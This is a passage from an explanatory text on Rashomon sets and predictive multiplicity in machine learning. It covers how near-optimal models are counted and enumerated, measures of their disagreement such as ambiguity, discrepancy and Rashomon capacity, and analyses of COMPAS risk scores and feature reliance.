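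Nobody can check the first theorem's assumption, because it concerns the true Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public classification data sets. They ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to random forests, and estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven. Where the ratio was largest, the methods' training accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and all of them were nearly as accurate on new cases as on the training data. But the methods sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, so similar performance does not show that the Rashomon set is large.

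The ratios that the paper calls large were about 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%. They are so small largely because of the class of models chosen. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, where it makes its predictions, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to assign yes or no to them. Nearly all of these assignments are absurd. Drawing trees at random would almost never find a good one, so Semenova and colleagues let the training data choose each leaf's prediction and then corrected the estimate for the bias this introduced, a technique called importance sampling.

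These ratios are far below the 1% in the numerical example. At 10⁻³⁷%, the random-draw argument would need a "simple" class of about 5 × 10³⁹ models. The argument explains why size could matter, but gives no useful guarantee at the measured ratios. The better evidence is that simple models performed well on the data sets with the largest ratios.

### Deeper trees and noisier labels

As a model class grows, its best error falls and its Rashomon ratio can change. Semenova and colleagues plotted these two quantities against each other for trees of depth one to seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They call the result a *Rashomon curve*, which is typically shaped like the Greek letter Γ. While the class is too simple for the data, extra depth reduces the error, and the ratio stays about the same or rises. Once the class is flexible enough, the ratio drops steeply with extra depth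 and the error barely falls.

They found this trend in all 52 data sets they examined, 38 for classification and 14 for regression. Some of the curves show only part of the shape. On a credit-card data set, for instance, even the shallowest trees did about as well as deeper ones, so only the vertical part appeared. Counting partial curves makes the trend easier to find in every data set. The regression results are harder to interpret because the plots show the volume instead of the ratio for polynomials of degree one to eight. A full polynomial in three variables has four coefficients at degree one and 165 at degree eight, so comparing the two volumes is like comparing a length with an area.

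The corner of the curve marks the simplest class that still fits the training data well. Semenova and colleagues recommend choosing this class, and on their data sets this either improved performance on new cases or made no difference. An analyst can approximate the corner without measuring any ratio by starting with the most complex class and simplifying until the training error jumps.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted the trees exactly and confirmed on 14 data sets that the ratio falls with depth. On six data sets, the pattern ratio of linear models also fell as the number of variables rose from one to four. The number of good models usually grows with complexity, but more slowly than the number of bad ones.

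They prove this for full trees under two main assumptions. The first is that some features are too uninformative to make a good tree on their own. The second is that in every leaf of every good tree, correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by at least a share ε of the whole data set. Reversing any leaf's prediction then uses up the entire tolerance, so a given arrangement of splits has essentially one good labelling, while the number of possible labellings rises from 16 at depth two to 256 at depth three. They consider both assumptions typical in practice, but the second is demanding for deep trees. With 128 leaves it can hold only if ε is below 0.8%, because the surpluses cannot add up to more than the whole data set. For deep trees and larger tolerances, the measured decline is stronger evidence than the proof.

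The 2023 paper also tested the effect of noise directly by randomly reversing up to 25% of the labels in 12 data sets. It recomputed the Rashomon set of sparse trees of depth four for each of 25 random draws at each noise level. The number of trees and the number of prediction patterns both rose on average, and because the class of models stayed the same, the ratios rose too. This supports the earlier explanation of why the Rashomon effect is common in noisy problems, though the paper says the connection rests mostly on experiments. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond losses that count mistakes, because some losses penalise confident mistakes so heavily that a single outlier could determine which models belong to the set.

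Noise in the features can raise the Rashomon ratio even while it shrinks the Rashomon set. For regression, such noise acts like a ridge penalty of C times the sum of the squared coefficients. With two uncorrelated features of variance 1, raising C from 0.1 to 1 cuts the area of the Rashomon set by 45%. It also rules out large coefficients, which shrinks the area of the model class by 90%, so the ratio becomes 5.5 times as large. Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio always rises in this setting.

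### Finding every good decision tree

For some model classes, researchers can list every member of the set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this for trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, using an algorithm called TreeFARMS. Checking every possible tree in turn would be impractical, since just ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth four or less.

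TreeFARMS gives each tree a score, called the objective, which adds a penalty λ for every leaf:

objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The set contains every tree whose objective is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree, so ε is a proportion, not a number of percentage points. If λ is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and misclassifies 25% of cases, its objective is 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30. With ε at 0.10, the limit is 0.33, so a tree with three leaves that misclassifies 30% of cases can belong to the set. Some members may therefore be noticeably less accurate than the best tree but qualify because they are smaller.

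TreeFARMS first finds the best objective and computes the limit. It then builds trees from the top down and abandons a partial tree as soon as it can tell that no completion would meet the limit. To check this, it adds the mistakes in the settled leaves to the penalty for all the leaves so far, and assumes that the unfinished parts will make no mistakes. If a partial tree has four leaves and its settled leaves misclassify 28% of all cases, the best objective it could achieve is 0.32, so the algorithm keeps it. But the unfinished parts may contain cases with identical features and different outcomes, which no tree can tell apart. If this makes mistakes unavoidable on a further 2% of all cases, the best achievable objective rises to 0.34, and the algorithm discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.

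There can still be too many surviving trees to store one by one. TreeFARMS saves memory by grouping subtrees that handle the same cases and have the same objective value. In a small example from the paper, a tree's left branch can take five forms and its right branch three, which makes 15 trees. One exceeds the limit, and the other 14 have only three different objective values, so the algorithm stores three groups that point to the shared branches. Grouping helps because the number of possible objective values is roughly the number of cases, which is often far smaller than the number of trees.

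Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with methods that produce many trees by random sampling, and gave each about the same running time. The table shows five of their data sets, with λ at 0.01 and ε at 0.10 (0.15 for the voting records). COMPAS contains criminal records used to predict rearrest, FICO contains credit records, and Monk2 is an artificial puzzle. The tree counts are the published rates multiplied by the running times.

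| Data set | Cases | Features | TreeFARMS time | Trees in the set | Found by a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk2 | 169 | 11 | 46 seconds | 106 million | none |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 3 seconds | 265,000 | about 200 |
| Restaurant coupons | 1,417 | 15 | 5 minutes | 440 million | about 7,800 |
| FICO | 10,459 | 17 | 64 minutes | 81,000 | about 12,400 |
| Congressional votes | 435 | 32 | 17 seconds | 1 | 1 |

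The number of near-optimal trees varies enormously between data sets, from one for the voting records to over a hundred million for the artificial puzzle, which has only 169 cases. Xin and colleagues conclude that sampling finds "at best a tiny sliver" of the set. That is true of most of their data sets, but the random forest found about 15% of the trees for the credit data. A study that trains some models and keeps those that pass can therefore miss most of the set, since most of the trees in it are ones that these common methods seldom produce.

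The counts are sensitive to the settings. With λ at 0.005 and ε at 0.15, the COMPAS set grows from 265,000 trees to about 10¹². That is too many to store individually, but an analyst can still use the grouped structure to sample trees uniformly at random.

Many of the listed trees also express the same rule in different forms. If an outcome is positive only when two features are both present, a tree can test either feature first and make the same predictions for every input. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) converted the trees that TreeFARMS found into a standard logical form and identified many duplicates.

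### Where enumeration stops being feasible

Newer algorithms have made exact enumeration practical for more problems. SORTD, introduced in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), lists trees in order from the best objective to the worst. TreeFARMS needs a tolerance in advance, but a SORTD user can stop after, say, 10,000 trees and know that no better tree is missing. With the same tolerance, SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. According to the paper, enumeration is still likely to become intractable for deeper trees, larger data sets or larger Rashomon sets. Finding even one optimal tree is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every large problem.

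*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports how long it takes to compute Rashomon sets of decision trees. SORTD, an exact method, took 34 hours and 22 gigabytes of memory on a data set about customers leaving a company, with 5,000 cases and 472 features. It took 32 hours on one about electricity, with 38,474 cases and 264 features. PRAXIS, the paper's own algorithm, took 35 seconds and about five minutes respectively, but it only approximates the set and may miss members. On both data sets, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than the best tree from RESPLIT, another approximate method, and none of RESPLIT's trees belonged to the set. On a third data set, with 451 features, PRAXIS needed 50 minutes and 29 gigabytes. The share of the set that PRAXIS recovers was checked against exact enumeration, so it is known only for problems that an exact method can solve.

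There are infinitely many models with continuous parameters, so researchers cannot list them all, but they can list the models' patterns of predictions on a dataset. For linear models with at most four variables, Semenova and colleagues first checked, for each case in the data, whether any model in the Rashomon set misclassifies it. If none does, every model in the set makes the same prediction for that case, and the search can skip it. The algorithm then branches over the remaining cases and abandons any combination of predictions that would exceed the error tolerance. For large neural networks, researchers instead estimate the set's volume by sampling.

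## Measuring how much equally good models disagree

We cannot tell from the size of a Rashomon set how much its models disagree. Hsu and Calmon compare a set of three models that give a person scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40 with a set of two models that give scores of 0.15 and 0.90. The second set is smaller, but the person's score depends much more on which model a lender uses.

Several later measures of disagreement build on two that Marx and colleagues defined for yes-or-no predictions. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases whose prediction at least one model in the Rashomon set would change. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model in the set. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

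ambiguity = (1/n) × Σ max 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max (1/n) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

where each maximum runs over all models f in R(ε). The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity allows a different dissenting model for each person, while for discrepancy a single model has to supply all the conflicts. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity.

### The 100-case example

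The example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features shows how much the two measures can differ. Each row of the table stands for 25 cases, and the four models are the best linear classifiers.

| Features present | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | + | + | − | + | + |
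| Both | − | + | − | − | − |

All four models are 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50% whichever model is the baseline. If the baseline is model A, switching to D would change the predictions in the first row, switching to C those in the second, and switching to B those in the third. Switching to any of the three would change those in the fourth. Every prediction would therefore change under at least one other model, so ambiguity is 100%.

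Discrepancy has a ceiling that depends on the baseline's accuracy. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong. Each disagreement therefore needs a mistake by one model or the other, and the share of cases on which they disagree can't be larger than the sum of their error rates. A model in the Rashomon set has an error of at most error(f₀) + ε, so

discrepancy ≤ error(f₀) + (error(f₀) + ε) = 2 × error(f₀) + ε

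In the example, the baseline error is 25% and ε is zero, so the ceiling on disagreement is 50%. The four models reach it because no two of them make the same mistake. Real models usually share many mistakes, and each case that two models both get wrong lowers the number of possible disagreements between them by two.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, a baseline error of 20% gives a ceiling of 41% on discrepancy, and an error of 5% gives 11%. Marx and colleagues conclude that a less accurate baseline allows more conflicting predictions, and they advise measuring both discrepancy and ambiguity with the best baseline available. The ceiling doesn't apply to ambiguity, which in the example is four times the error rate.

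### How often two models agree

Ambiguity counts a person as affected whether one model in a thousand dissents or half of them do. The self-consistency of Cooper and colleagues, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person, separates these cases. They estimate it as the share of pairs that agree among B trained models. If B₁ of the models predict yes and B₀ predict no,

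self-consistency ≈ 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

In every row of the table, three models make the same prediction and the fourth makes the opposite one, so the self-consistency estimate is 1 − (2 × 1 × 3)/(4 × 3) = 0.5 for all 100 cases. This calculation treats the four classifiers as four runs of one training process. A real process might produce model A almost every time. Self-consistency would then be close to 1 for every case, although ambiguity would still be 100%.

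Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a simpler measure, the *conflict ratio*, which is the share of models in the Rashomon set that give a person the minority prediction. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and in the example it is 0.25 for everyone. They also define *δ-ambiguity* as the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen cut-off δ. A cut-off of zero gives ordinary ambiguity. In the example, δ-ambiguity is 100% with a cut-off of 0.2 and zero with a cut-off of 0.3.

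In every row of the table, three of the four models are right, so a majority vote is right about all 100 cases. The vote can do this because, unlike the four models, it is not a linear classifier. The two features fully determine these 100 outcomes, and the models disagreed only because their class was too simple to express the rule. Marx and colleagues name a badly chosen model class as one cause of predictive multiplicity, along with feature selection and hidden subgroups. An analyst who finds high ambiguity should therefore try a richer class before concluding that the outcomes are unpredictable.

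### When models predict probabilities

Many lenders, doctors and judges see an estimated risk instead of a yes or no. For them, counting the decisions that change between models can overstate or understate how much the models disagree. Hsu and Calmon warn that the count overstates disagreement when nearly equal scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) shows how the count can understate it. Two linear models fitted to 400 artificial cases made the same yes-or-no predictions and had almost the same log loss (0.41 and 0.42), but one estimated the risk for a particular case at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

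For each person, Watson-Daniels and colleagues compute a *viable prediction range*, which extends from the lowest to the highest risk that any model in the Rashomon set gives that person. Some values in between may not come from any model. They also extend ambiguity and discrepancy to risk estimates by counting a conflict only when an estimate differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount, δ. This δ is a difference in probability, whereas the earlier δ is a share of models. If the model that gives 9.3% is the baseline, the case above counts as a conflict when δ is 20 percentage points but not when it is 35.

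The range of estimates can be wider than the largest change from the baseline. If estimates range from 10% to 40% and the baseline is 25%, the range is 30 points wide, but no model's estimate differs from the baseline by more than 15 points. The right δ depends on how the estimate is used, since a five-point difference might change a treatment but not a parole decision.

To find the range for logistic regression, a linear method that outputs probabilities, Watson-Daniels and colleagues take one person at a time and impose a condition such as "this person's risk must be at least 40%". They then fit the model with the lowest loss that meets the condition. If that loss is within the tolerance, 40% is a viable estimate; otherwise, no model in the set gives the person a risk that high. They repeat this for a grid of values above and below the baseline estimate. Each fit is a convex problem, with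 no misleading local minima, so the answer is reliable. When the tolerance applies to a ranking measure instead of the loss, the method can miss some models and gives only a lower bound on ambiguity.

In experiments on synthetic data, multiplicity was greater when the two outcomes were hard to separate. It most affected unusual cases close to the boundary between yes and no. When the data consisted of a majority and a minority group, the minority had more conflicting estimates.

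### Rashomon capacity

Hsu and Calmon wanted a single number for how far apart different models' scores for the same person are. It had to be lowest only when all the scores are the same, and highest only when, for each possible outcome, some model is certain of it. They proposed *Rashomon capacity*, a measure drawn from information theory.

Imagine a sender who picks one of the models and a receiver who has to guess which. The receiver sees only one outcome, yes or no, which the sender draws at random using the probability that the chosen model gives to this person. If every model gives the same probability, the receiver learns nothing about the choice. If one model gives 0 and another gives 1, the receiver can identify the chosen one with certainty, which is worth one bit of information. *Channel capacity* is the average amount the receiver learns when the sender picks models with whatever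 frequencies make this amount largest:

capacity = max [ H(Σ wⱼpⱼ) − Σ wⱼH(pⱼ) ]

Here pⱼ is the score from model j, wⱼ is how often the sender picks that model, and H is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. The maximum runs over all possible weights.

With scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the best weights are equal, so the average score is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each score has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so the capacity is about 0.03 bits. With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but each score has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. Hsu and Calmon report 2 raised to the power of the capacity, which ranges from 1 to the number of possible outcomes. This gives 1.02 for the first pair of scores and 1.44 for the second. A value of 2 would mean that the models are completely split between yes and no.

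Hsu and Calmon prove that even when the Rashomon set is infinite, a person's capacity can be determined from no more models than there are possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, these are the models that give the person the lowest and highest scores, so the capacity depends only on the two ends of the viable prediction range. For neural networks, they look for these models by slightly changing the weights of a trained model until its loss reaches the limit.

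Rashomon capacity is hard to translate into practical consequences. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 could lead to different loan decisions, but their capacity is barely above the minimum. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the number can look small even when scores vary significantly. The measure also gives more weight to gaps near 0 or 1. Scores of 0 and 0.2 have a capacity of about 0.11 bits, nearly four times that of 0.4 and 0.6, yet with a threshold of 0.5 only 0.4 and 0.6 lead to different decisions. Hsu and Calmon recommend measuring multiplicity in both scores and decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, each person's capacity is either zero or one bit, and ambiguity is the share of people with one bit.

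### Worst cases and averages

Some of these measures depend on the most extreme model in the set, while others average over many models.

| Measure | How it treats the models | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Worst case, separately for each person | Whether one model dissents or half of them |
| Discrepancy | Worst case, one model for everyone | People whom only other models would affect |
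| Viable prediction range | Worst case for each person | How many models come near either end |
| Rashomon capacity | Worst case for each person | Whether the scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold |
| Conflict ratio | Average over the set | The size of the gap between scores |
| Self-consistency | Average over pairs of training runs | Models that training seldom produces |

Averaging across models requires deciding how much each model counts. If every decision tree in a Rashomon set gets the same weight, a rule that appears in 50 forms counts 50 times. Self-consistency instead weights models by how often training produces them, so it can change when the developer changes the training procedure. Worst-case measures need no weights, but they are sensitive to the model class. George and colleagues observed that a very flexible class can contain, for almost any person, a model that makes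 an exception for them.

A limited search also affects the two kinds of measure differently. Adding models to a collection can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, so a sample of the Rashomon set underestimates it. The conflict ratio can be too high or too low, depending on which models the sample contains.

### Finding the worst case with integer programming

Computing ambiguity exactly requires proving that no equally good model in the class gives a different prediction for anyone counted as unaffected. Training more models can't prove this. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues prove it with *integer programming*, a method for finding the best solution to a problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

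The difficulty is that the number of mistakes stays constant as a model's weights change and then jumps when a case crosses the dividing line. Training methods that follow the slope of the loss get no guidance from such a function. The integer program therefore gives each case i its own variable aᵢ, which is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline about that case and 0 if it disagrees. With predictions written as +1 and −1, the following constraint ties the variable to the weights:

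M × aᵢ ≥ γ + f₀(xᵢ) × s(xᵢ)

Here s(xᵢ) is the new classifier's weighted sum for the case, γ is a tiny positive number and M is a large one. If the new classifier agrees with the baseline, f₀(xᵢ) and s(xᵢ) have the same sign, so the right side is positive and aᵢ must be 1. If it disagrees by more than γ, the right side is negative and aᵢ can be 0. To find the discrepancy, the solver minimizes the sum of the aᵢ while another constraint keeps the error within the tolerance.

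Computing ambiguity requires solving one such problem for each person. The solver looks for the most accurate linear classifier that gives this person the opposite of the baseline prediction. If the baseline has an error of 32.7% and this classifier has an error of 33.2%, the person's prediction can be reversed at any tolerance of at least half a percentage point. Solving the problem once per person therefore gives the ambiguity at every tolerance.

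Trying all combinations of zeros and ones is infeasible, because 5,000 cases have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them. Instead, the solver fixes a few variables at a time and lets the others take fractional values. Solving this easier problem gives a limit on how good any completion could be. If that limit is worse than a solution the solver has already found, it discards all completions of those fixed values. If time runs out before the search ends, the solver still returns upper and lower bounds on the best possible value. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours per data set for each of fitting the baseline, computing discrepancy and computing ambiguity.

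### Conflicting predictions of reoffending

Marx and colleagues applied these programs to eight data sets about people in the American criminal justice system. Two came from the COMPAS records that the news organisation ProPublica published, and the others from federal studies of felony defendants and released prisoners. The models predicted rearrest or, in one data set, failure to appear in court. The data sets had between 5,380 and 114,522 cases and about 20 features each. The researchers repeated cases with the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The best linear classifiers were wrong on 31% to 38% of the training cases and about the same share of the test cases.

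With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. On the COMPAS data about rearrest for any crime, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. A court that switched models could change at most 17% of the predictions, but 44% of the people had a prediction that some competing model would reverse. Discrepancy was far below its mathematical maximum of 66% because the two most different models shared about three quarters of their mistakes. These two models also disagreed on 15% of the test cases, so their disagreement wasn't limited to the training data.

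For each person, the integer program finds only the most accurate classifier that reverses their prediction, so the 44% figure does not show how many models would reverse it. However, linear classifiers with about 20 yes-or-no features can't easily make an exception for one individual, because everyone with the same features must get the same prediction. This makes the figure harder to dismiss than a similar one from a very flexible class of models.

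On the COMPAS data about violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for Caucasians. Choosing a model without examining the alternatives therefore affects African-Americans' predictions far more, which an overall ambiguity figure would have hidden. These percentages don't show which group's predictions were more often wrong.

Adding a second criterion can still leave many models to choose from. In the data about any rearrest, Marx and colleagues looked for competing models with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups. They found 102 models that were within one percentage point of the best on this criterion as well.

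They also tested what an analyst could learn without integer programming by training 1,100 logistic regressions on the same COMPAS data, varying only the strength of two penalties on large coefficients. This pool gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with the exact values of 44% and 17%. They concluded that an analyst can use such a pool to detect predictive multiplicity but not to rule it out.

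### When a few hundred models are enough

Frohnapfel and colleagues got a more encouraging result with fewer models. They used the TreeFARMS algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse decision trees for a version of the COMPAS data, which contained more than two million trees. Ambiguity over the full set was 52%. They also trained 500 trees in ordinary ways and measured an ambiguity of 48%, so this smaller collection identified about 92% of the people with conflicting predictions.

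This is compatible with the finding by Xin and colleagues that ordinary training recovers only a sliver of the Rashomon set, because a search can miss nearly all the trees and still find most of the disagreements. If 1% of the models give a person a different prediction from the rest, a random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one model in 100,000 does, the chance is about 0.5%. The 500 trees were not a random sample of the set, but the same reasoning suggests that few of the conflicts depended on extremely rare trees.

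The 1,100 logistic regressions likely did so much worse because they were too similar; the number of models doesn't explain the result. They all learned from the same cases, and changing a penalty tends to change a linear model gradually. By contrast, Frohnapfel and colleagues varied the settings of their trees and also gave each tree a different random resample of the training data.

One test of resampling used artificial data in which half the cases lay in a region where the two outcomes were equally likely. The true conflict ratio was 0.5. Even in that region, 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 cases largely agreed, despite differences in their settings. A collection of 200 trees, each trained on a random draw of 800 cases, came much closer to the true ratio. On American survey data about employment, training every tree on the same people again found the fewest conflicts. Removing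 one feature at random from each tree's data revealed fewer conflicts than resampling the people.

The two COMPAS results also come from different model classes and tolerances. Marx and colleagues considered every linear classifier within one percentage point of the best. Frohnapfel and colleagues used small trees and allowed a difference of 0.05 in a score that combines accuracy with the number of leaves. A looser tolerance admits more models, which may make conflicts common enough to appear in a small sample. In the tree experiments on artificial and employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed accuracy to drop by ten percentage points, so some of those conflicts came from models that many developers would reject. No one can yet check the approximation for large neural networks, because there is no complete list of models to compare it with.

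The approximation was less consistent for people about whom many models disagree. The trained trees overestimated δ-ambiguity for COMPAS and for a data set on student dropout, and tended to underestimate it for a European social survey. Frohnapfel and colleagues attribute such deviations to differences in weighting, since TreeFARMS counts every tree equally while ordinary training produces some trees more often than others. They argue that their collection of trained trees is closer to what developers would deploy.

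Frohnapfel and colleagues want measurements that take little computation because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. They read this as a reason to report how much equally accurate models disagree about an individual. A company that sells hiring software could store a few hundred alternative models, and an employer could run them on each new applicant and send cases with a high conflict ratio to a human reviewer. They say these checks would go beyond what the Act requires of employers and other users, and that technical standards will determine how providers must measure performance.

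However, a conflict ratio is an imperfect substitute for individual accuracy, because models can all agree on a wrong prediction. A ratio of zero may mean only that the stored models are too similar.

### A score for small ensembles

If a system averages several models, the relevant question becomes whether another group of models from the same Rashomon set would have given a different answer. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, published a score for this in September 2026. It starts with the *ensemble margin*, the distance between the average score and 0.5, and subtracts a penalty for instability:

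consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|

Here v is a slightly altered version of the input x, and the second average runs over the models k in the ensemble and many such alterations. For language models, the alterations apply to the embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents a text. If five models give an average score of 0.80, and small alterations change their individual scores by 0.08 on average, the consistency is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The system accepts predictions with high consistency and refers the rest to a human expert.

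Banerjee and colleagues tested this on language models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular tasks. For each combination of model and task, they kept 100 versions that differed only in the random seed and had error rates within three percentage points of the best. One task was to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. On this task, about 40% of the wrong answers were not referred when a single model was used. The share fell to about 25% with ensembles of three and about 15% with all 100. Ensembles of ten achieved most of the improvement.

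The improvement required extra human work. The cut-off allowed the share of referred cases to be as high as the error rate plus 15 percentage points. The error rate on this task was about 17%, so up to about 32% of all cases could be referred.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that if a case has high consistency under the average of the whole Rashomon set, a small ensemble will probably give it high consistency too. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of models and the number of alterations. But the proof assumes that all models in the set give the case nearly the same score, and the guarantee is weak for ensembles of practical size. Suppose every model is within 0.1 of the average score, and we allow the consistency to fall by 0.01, the margin used in the experiments. One term of the bound on the failure probability then falls to 5% only with about 3,000 models.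 Banerjee and colleagues call the bound conservative and rely on the experiments to show that ten models are often enough.

The score measures disagreement between models only indirectly. Two models that give 0.65 and 0.95 have the same average, and therefore the same ensemble margin, as two that both give 0.80. Ten models that all give 0.52 get a low consistency score even though they agree perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues report that their score nevertheless correlates more strongly with established measures of multiplicity than earlier consistency scores do. A prediction can be doubtful because the models disagree or because they are all unsure. This distinction may not matter for deciding which cases a person should review, but it does matter for finding out whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently.

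## Equal accuracy for different reasons

Two models can agree on every case in the test data and still use different features. Ambiguity and discrepancy are then both zero, because they compare only predictions. Breiman's three regressions, which shared hardly any variables, were an early sign of this. Researchers call it *explanation multiplicity* when equally good models base the same prediction on different features. It matters in practice because if a feature becomes unreliable, only the models that depend on it go wrong.

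### How much a model relies on a feature

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's dependence on a feature by scrambling it. Each person keeps their outcome and their other features, but gets the scrambled feature's value from someone else. The feature then has the same overall distribution as before but carries no information about the person. *Model reliance* is the factor by which scrambling raises the loss:

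model reliance = loss with the feature scrambled / loss on the original data

A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the loss. Breiman used a similar measure for random forests, based on a single random shuffle, while Fisher, Rudin and Dominici average over all possible swaps between two people. Values can fall below 1, for example when a feature raises the model's predicted risk but lowers the actual risk. In that case there is usually a better model that ignores the feature.

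Model reliance describes one model, while *model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model in the class depends much on the feature, and an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature.

### An example with two thermometers

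Suppose a building manager predicts each day's electricity use for cooling from two thermometers on the same roof. Both readings are normally distributed and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. Electricity use equals half of the first reading plus half of the second, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. For a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared error as the loss,

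reliance on x₁ = 1 + 2w₁(c − ρw₂) / loss

where ρ is the correlation between the thermometers and c is the covariance of electricity use with the first reading, here 0.995. The table compares three models.

| Model | Loss | Loss with thermometer 1 scrambled | Reliance on thermometer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.250 | 0.750 | 3.0 |
| x₁ | 0.255 | 2.245 | 8.8 |
| x₂ | 0.255 | 0.255 | 1.0 |

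With a tolerance of 0.01, all three models belong to the Rashomon set. Model class reliance for the first thermometer ranges from about 1 to about 12. The highest value comes from a model close to 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, which gives the second thermometer a negative weight.

The predictions of the second and third models typically differ by only 0.14, while electricity use has a standard deviation of 1.1. On ordinary days the manager would hardly notice which model was running. But if the first thermometer breaks and gives readings unrelated to the weather, the loss of the model that uses it becomes almost nine times as large, while the other model's loss stays the same.

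A common alternative to scrambling a feature is to remove it and train again. Without the first thermometer, the best achievable loss rises from 0.250 to 0.255, or 2%. This small increase shows that the manager could do without that thermometer, but it doesn't measure how much the model already in use depends on it.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici also define a conditional version, which scrambles a feature only among cases that match on all the others. If the manager swaps the first thermometer's readings only between days on which the second gave the same reading, the loss of the model x₁ rises by about 8%. This rise measures how much of the model's accuracy comes from information that only the first thermometer provides. Conditional scrambling also avoids impossible inputs, such as a freezing reading next to a hot one. But exact matches are rare when there are many features, so analysts then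 have to make assumptions about how the features are related.

### How much COMPAS could rely on race and sex

Model class reliance can help when nobody outside a company can inspect its model. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and its formula is secret. The formula is known not to include race, but critics worry that it relies on race indirectly, through other information about the defendant.

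Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied the COMPAS violent-reoffending scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their models predict the score itself, so the results don't show how well anyone can predict reoffending. The models were flexible regressions with five inputs: age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. They chose a reference model using 500 defendants and used the other 2,873 to measure how much models rely on their inputs. The tolerance was about 10% of the reference model's loss.

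| Features scrambled together | Reliance of the reference model | Range over the Rashomon set | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models did not rely on race and sex at all, and scrambling these two variables raised the loss of any good model by at most 56%. This range does not overlap with the range for age, priors and the charge, so every good model in this sample relied more on those three variables than on race and sex. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, however.

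Applying this to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded stand-ins for them. Nobody can check this without access to COMPAS. In simulations where the true answer was known, the method's intervals were reliable when the model class was moderately wrong about the shape of the relationship, but not when it was badly wrong. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals became narrower around a biased answer.

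Even if the assumption holds, low reliance on recorded race does not make a score racially neutral. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici point out that prior convictions can partly stand in for race when the police disproportionately arrest some groups. The measure counts any such influence as reliance on prior convictions.

They computed the ranges without listing every model, by repeatedly minimizing weighted combinations of the ordinary loss and the scrambled loss. This is practical for linear models and the regressions used here, but they left computing the ranges for neural networks as an open problem.

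### The stress tests of 2020

For neural networks, the best-known early evidence comes from comparing retrained copies of a model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) to find out why models that do well on held-out data often fail in use.

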